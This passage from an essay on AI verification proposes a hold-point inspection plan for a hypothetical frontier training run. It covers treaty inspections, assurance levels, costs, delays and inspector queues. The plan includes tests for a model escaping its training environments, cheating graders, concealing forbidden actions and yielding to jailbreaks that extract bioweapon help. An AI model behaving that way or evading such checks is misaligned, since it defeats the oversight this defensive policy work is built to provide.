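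The same consensus rule weakens the draft's challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where a state suspects a breach. Once the council approves an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, but China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Adopting this rule would probably improve the MIRI draft more than adding inspectors would, although the two-member council would first need more members.

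Other parts of the draft depend less on consent. Inspectors would be continuously present at large computing sites, and if the technical body decided it couldn't adequately monitor the chips, the host would have to switch them off. Each country would also keep using its own satellites and intelligence services.

### Access without a release

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection". US and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. They could question employees and use AI to search the files. In an inspection plan this would count as surveillance, much like METR's work at Anthropic but for a rival government.

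In the article, inspectors also enforce limits on training and decide when a model may not be deployed. Read-only access doesn't give them the means to do either, so the agreement would have to specify whether an inspector's objection stops the work or only goes to the two governments. The proposal fits the second option better, in which inspectors couldn't stop work by withholding a release and the governments would decide how to respond to an objection.

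AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could still slow its rival's AI development through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These measures are so harsh that a government would want to be certain of a breach before using them, and denied access is better grounds for acting than a disputed test score. The article may underestimate how hard it would be to get inspectors in. It argues that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, but a government may tolerate some spying and still refuse to let a rival's officials into the building.

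### The meaning of a rival's signature

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest, AAL-1, is the best of current practice, and they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

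A rival state would want AAL-4 before signing a release, because its main concern is that the host will deceive it. Until AAL-4 is possible, an inspector may have honest reasons to refuse almost any release. Signing is also politically risky, since the host could later cite the signature as proof that its rival had approved the run.

An inspector who signs as a witness can attest to much less than one who releases a hold. They can record the date, the hash of the files, the tests they attended and anything the host refused to show them, without vouching for the model or consenting to its use. Two rival states could probably agree on such a statement now, and a false one would be easier to expose than a false judgement that a model is safe.

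## A worked inspection and test plan for one AI model

Four hold points are enough for one frontier model if inspectors cover its other stages with witness points, review points and surveillance. The developer and model in the plan below are imaginary, and the numerical limits are only starting points for discussion.

The developer trains on 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips for 90 days, with 60 days of pretraining, 5 of mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 25 of reinforcement learning. It will sell access to the model and keep the weights on its own servers. The national inspector works for the developer's government and can release holds. The foreign inspector works for a rival state under a treaty and may attend but can't stop the work.

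| Activity | Acceptance criteria | Record | Notice (business days) | Developer | National inspector | Foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the run | Chips, time and computation agree with one another | Signed notice | 30 | Performs | Review | Review |
| Start pretraining | Site security suits the forecast abilities; data files match their hashes | Security audit, forecasts, hashes | 20 | Performs, own hold | **Hold** | Witness |
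| Pretrain the model | Hashes still match; computation stays within the declared total | Automatic log | None | Performs | Surveillance | Surveillance |
| Test five checkpoints | Scores fall within the forecast range and below the stop limit | Sealed checkpoints, scores | 2 | Performs | Witness | Witness |
| Fine-tune on written examples | No faulty example in a random 300 | Hashes, sample results | 2 | Performs, own hold | Witness | Review |
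| Open the reinforcement-learning environments | No trick earns a reward in trial attempts; no route to the open internet | Trial results, network test | 10 | Performs, own hold | **Hold** | Witness |
| Run reinforcement learning | No escape from an environment; cheating below the agreed rate | Logs, flagged transcripts | None | Performs | Surveillance | Surveillance |
| Choose a version | Choice follows a rule dated before the tests | Scores of all candidates | 1 | Performs, own hold | Witness | Review |
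| Give the model real access inside the company | No concealed forbidden action in 299 test tasks; safeguards suit its measured cyber ability | Test report with the hash of the weights | 5 | Performs, own hold | **Hold** | Witness |
| Monitor internal use | 14 days without a serious unexplained incident | Incident log | None | Performs | Surveillance | Review |
| Release to the public | Weights, filters and tools match the record; no help with weapons in 299 jailbreak attempts | Hashes, test report | 5 | Performs, own hold | **Hold** | Witness |
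| Change the released model | Change is on the permitted list | Change log | None | Performs | Review | Review |

"Own hold" means the developer's safety staff must sign before the company gives notice, much as a South Australian contractor must inspect its own pipe first. The notice period is the time inspectors have to attend, run tests and reply. When it ends, the usual default rules apply.

Training beyond the declared computation or scoring above the stop limit adds a hold for the national inspector. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the foreign inspector should also have to release the final hold, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

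### Why only four

The Missouri Department of Transportation's *Hold Points* lists 30 hold points for road and bridge work, many more than this plan has. Many of them come just before a crew pours concrete or fills a trench. A crew waiting at one culvert can usually work on another, but a training run is a single job that occupies the whole cluster, so a hold can leave all of it idle. Training also needs fewer holds because inspectors can run many of their tests later on saved checkpoints.

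The hold before pretraining ensures that the site is secure before there are weights to steal and that the data hashes are recorded before the run starts.

The hold before reinforcement learning is meant to catch faulty graders and open network routes before the model starts to act. The next hold comes before the model first handles employees' credentials and live systems.

The hold before public release is the hardest to justify, because the developer can withdraw a faulty service after release, although it cannot take back weapon instructions that a customer has already copied.

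Missouri's list also suggests two refinements. When a contractor replaces a bridge deck, the department inspects the girders after about the first 250 square feet of the old deck has been removed, before the same mistake can damage the rest. Inspectors could similarly concentrate their surveillance of reinforcement learning on the first day. For some culverts, Missouri forbids inspection until at least 30 days after the earthworks are finished, presumably because a pipe can deform as the ground settles. The 14 days of monitored internal use also give slower faults time to appear.

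### A failed test before public release

Suppose the model has passed its tests for internal use, and staff have worked with it for two weeks. In the tests before public release, four of the 299 jailbreak attempts get usable help with a biological weapon. The criterion was zero successes, so the hold stays in force. With four, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

The developer sends a non-conformance notice the next business day and then investigates. It finds that the model's refusals fail when a request is spread over a long conversation, which was rare in the safety examples. In its report, the developer proposes further training on new examples. The report is also a hold point, as in South Australia, but the inspector gets three business days to review it instead of ten because they have already seen the failed tests.

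Retraining takes three business days on a tenth of the chips and costs about $2.6 million in computing. It also produces new weights, which affect the earlier decisions in different ways.

| Earlier decision | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Release to start pretraining | Stands, because the base model is the same |
| Release of the training environments | Stands for unchanged environments; a new one needs its own release |
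| Choice of version | Lapses, and the developer compares the candidates again |
| Release for internal use | Covers the old version but not the retrained one |
| Permission to run fewer jailbreak tests on routine updates | Lapses |

The last line follows a rule from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport. A contractor with consistently good results may ask to cut the frequency of a test by up to half, but a single non-conformance in that activity cancels the permission.

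Staff can keep using the old version because its release covers those weights and the fault concerns what customers might extract. If the fault were that the model hid forbidden actions, the inspector should suspend internal use as well.

The failure also raises doubts about older models that passed similar tests. Under the South Australian rules, a contractor that recalibrates a measuring instrument must report how any adjustment affects work done since the previous calibration. A test set without long conversations is like a gauge that reads low, so the developer should list every model that passed it, including those already on sale.

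| Step after the failed test | Business days |
|---|---|
| Notice | 1 |
| Investigation and report | 4 |
| Inspector's review of the report | 3 |
| Retraining | 3 |
| Repeat of the tests for internal use | 5 |
| Monitored internal use | 10 |
| Repeat of the tests for public release | 5 |
| **Total** | **31** |

The release is therefore about six weeks late. If the developer had instead spent a day adding a stronger filter, the weights would not have changed, so it could have skipped the internal-use tests and the two weeks of monitoring. The delay would then have been 14 business days.

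Because a release lapses when the weights change, developers have an incentive to patch a filter even when the fault is in the model. The main protection is that the inspector reviews the report before the repair and can reject a repair that doesn't address the cause. A shorter period of monitored use after minor retraining would also weaken the incentive.

### The cost of idle chips

None of the four holds has to leave the cluster idle. The developer can submit its security audit while the chips finish earlier work, and its environments during pretraining. Training is over before the last two. The cost of idle chips comes from late inspectors and unplanned stops, and a simple formula estimates it:

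idle cost = chips × hourly price × hours × share that cannot be given other work

With 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, a 72-hour stop costs $14.4 million if all the chips sit idle and $2.9 million if the developer finds other work for 80 percent of them. Current prices are higher. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82 an hour for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median posted price of $5.45 for a group of the newest chips in November, although large customers usually negotiate lower rates.

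Clusters can also be much bigger. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in May 2026 had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, and the group expected several sites to reach about a million by November.

| Cluster | Price per chip-hour | 72 hours, all idle | 72 hours, 80% given other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, round figures | $2.00 | $14.4 million | $2.9 million |
| 100,000 H100s | $2.82 | $20.3 million | $4.1 million |
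| 100,000 B200s | $3.68 | $26.5 million | $5.3 million |
| 100,000 new chips at posted prices | $5.45 | $39.2 million | $7.8 million |
| Site equal to 1 million H100s | $2.82 | $203 million | $40.6 million |

The last row is probably too high, since newer chips do more work per dollar than an H100.

A real contract provides a check on the index price of $3.68 per chip-hour. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or about $123 million for 72 hours. The deal includes a data centre with more than 220,000 chips, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If those were all the chips, the price would be about $7.80 per chip-hour. The true figure is lower because the contract also covers capacity at a second site, but a developer may well pay more than the index price.

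At $3.68 per chip-hour, the 90-day training run in the example costs $795 million, which is plausible for a very large model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, although those estimates count hardware and energy instead of rent. A 72-hour stop adds 3.3 percent to the cost of the example run if every chip stands idle, and 0.7 percent if 80 percent of the chips get other work. These percentages don't depend on the price or the size of the cluster, because both change the cost of the stop and the cost of the run in the same proportion.

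The assumption about other work matters more than the price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, generating data and other research, so a large developer should have plenty of other jobs to run. But engineers need time to move those jobs onto a cluster set up for one huge run, and may not manage it during an unexpected stop. If the hold also barred research on similar models, far fewer of those jobs could run.

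### Inspectors and lost sales

The national inspector's work on this plan might take 500 person-days. A reasonable split would be 100 days on security and forecasts, 100 on pretraining, 100 on fine-tuning examples and environments, 60 on surveillance of reinforcement learning, 60 on the choice of version and the tests for internal use, and 80 on monitored use and public release. At an assumed $2,000 a day, including travel and overheads, the work would cost $1 million. Adding a foreign team of the same size would double the cost.

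The 100,000 chips cost $368,000 an hour, so the national inspector's entire work costs less than three hours of idle time. An authority should therefore employ more inspectors than it needs in an average week. Employing a spare inspector for a year of 220 working days costs as much as leaving the cluster idle for 72 minutes, and would still be worthwhile if scarce experts charged five times as much. But the public pays for the inspector while the developer pays for the idle chips, so a government may not benefit from the saving unless it charges developers a fee.

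Delaying a release can cost the developer far more than leaving chips idle. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. Suppose the example developer earns about half of that, $50 billion a year, and the new model would raise its revenue by 20 percent. Each day of delay then costs $27 million in sales, and each week $192 million. The six-week delay after the failed test costs nearly $1.2 billion, one and a half times the cost of training.

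That overstates the loss, because the developer saves the expense of serving those customers, and many will keep paying for the old model. The developer also loses fewer customers to competitors if they have to follow the same plan. The 20 percent is a guess, and halving it halves the result. Even so, commercial pressure will be strongest at the last hold, where each day of delay loses the most sales.

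Even if the inspectors are punctual, public release comes four weeks after training ends. A developer would spend part of that time on its own tests anyway. If the plan adds two of the four weeks, it costs about $384 million in lost sales. If its filters and tools were already final, the developer could start the jailbreak tests during monitored use and recover a week, which would be worth almost 200 times the cost of the national inspector's work.

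### If every inspector is a week late

Without delays, the developer releases the model 118 days after training starts. A week's delay at each of the four holds extends that to 146 days. The cluster is not needed for one week before pretraining and another before reinforcement learning. Those two weeks cost $124 million if the developer finds no other work for it, or $25 million if the developer finds work for 80 percent of the cluster. Four weeks of lost sales add about $770 million.

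A developer that expects the delay can avoid the idle time by submitting its audit and its environments a week earlier. It can't do this at the last two holds, because the inspector needs the finished model. The release then comes two weeks late, and the developer loses about $384 million in sales. Late inspectors cost the developer nothing at the witness points. If the foreign inspector also had to release each hold, and started only after the national inspector had finished, the delays could double.

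Fines stop being a sufficient deterrent when a delay would lose the developer more in sales than the fine. The maximum of 3 percent of turnover under the EU AI Act would be $1.5 billion for this developer, equal to about 55 days of lost sales. If inspectors were four weeks late at each of the last two holds, a company that cared only about money would do better to launch without a release and pay the fine. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals less than an hour of lost sales. An authority that can also order the model off the market has a stronger deterrent.

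At the 20-week median recently seen at Gateway 2, the last two holds would take three times as long as the training.

### If ten models are ready at once

Developers usually train more than one version of a model. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran each stage of Olmo 3's later training several times. Ten versions from the same base model need little extra inspection if the developer will use only one, because they share pretraining records and usually environments, and the other nine never get real access. Most of the extra work is surveillance, and software can read the additional transcripts.

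Inspections would back up, however, if ten versions all needed real access. In the example, choosing the version and testing it for internal use takes 60 person-days, so a team of 12 inspectors needs a week for each model. If ten arrive on the same Monday, the last one waits nine weeks for its tests to begin. Finishing all ten in the first week would take 120 inspectors.

Queues form even when there are enough inspectors on average, because models don't arrive at regular intervals. If models arrive at random and each test takes exactly one week, a standard formula gives the average wait as *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) weeks, where *u* is the fraction of time the team is busy.

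| Average arrivals for one team | Share of time in use | Average wait before tests begin |
|---|---|---|
| One model every two weeks | 50% | Half a week |
| Four models every five weeks | 80% | 2 weeks |
| Nine models every ten weeks | 90% | 4.5 weeks |
| One model a week or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

The plan therefore becomes unreliable well before the team is fully busy. When the team is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait exceeds four weeks, the point at which waiting costs a developer more than the largest EU fine. Real arrivals may cluster more than random ones, because developers may hurry to finish before a holiday or a rival's launch. A second team of 12 would cost about $5.3 million a year, less than a single developer would lose in sales from one day's delay.

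### If stages take hours

Some stages are already shorter than an ordinary notice period. Long-context training for *EngGPT2*, a language model trained on up to 512 chips, took about 20 hours (*EngGPT2* (2026)). An inspector entitled to one business day's notice plus travel time could arrive after it had finished. AI agents may soon shorten many other stages. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

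In the example, the developer has 65 days between the start of pretraining and the start of reinforcement learning, so it can give ten business days' notice of its environments without stopping work. If development sped up more than about 4.6 times, those 65 days would shrink to less than the two weeks of notice. The cluster would then sit idle unless the environments were ready before pretraining began, which is unlikely if agents design new environments during the run.

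If training ran ten times faster, it would take nine days, but the tests and monitored use afterwards would still take four weeks. Inspection would then take up three-quarters of the time from the start of training to public release, compared with a quarter in the original plan.

Much of the checking can also become faster. A server could release a hold automatically when the hash matches and every listed test passes, and call an inspector only for an unusual score or a request for new permissions. The 299 test tasks can run in parallel, so the total time depends mainly on the longest one. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in on AISI's Zero Energy network took more than five hours, so a thorough set of tests might take about a day.

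If agents produce a new version every six hours, four more will appear during a one-day test. Staff would have to use the last tested version for real work and keep the newer ones isolated. This could continue indefinitely, but the plan fails if the developer insists on using each new version immediately.

Monitored use is harder to shorten. A thousand agents might complete more tasks in a day than the staff would in two weeks, so the criterion could specify a number of tasks instead of 14 days. That would catch faults that appear once in many thousands of tasks, but not those that develop over weeks of continuous work. Like the settling of the ground around a Missouri culvert, those faults take time to develop, however many agents or inspectors are added.

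When agents do most of the development, the hold before real access matters more than the other three. A new model might start training its successor within hours, using the company's code and computers, so an inspector who missed that hold would have little time to keep a fault from spreading to the next model.
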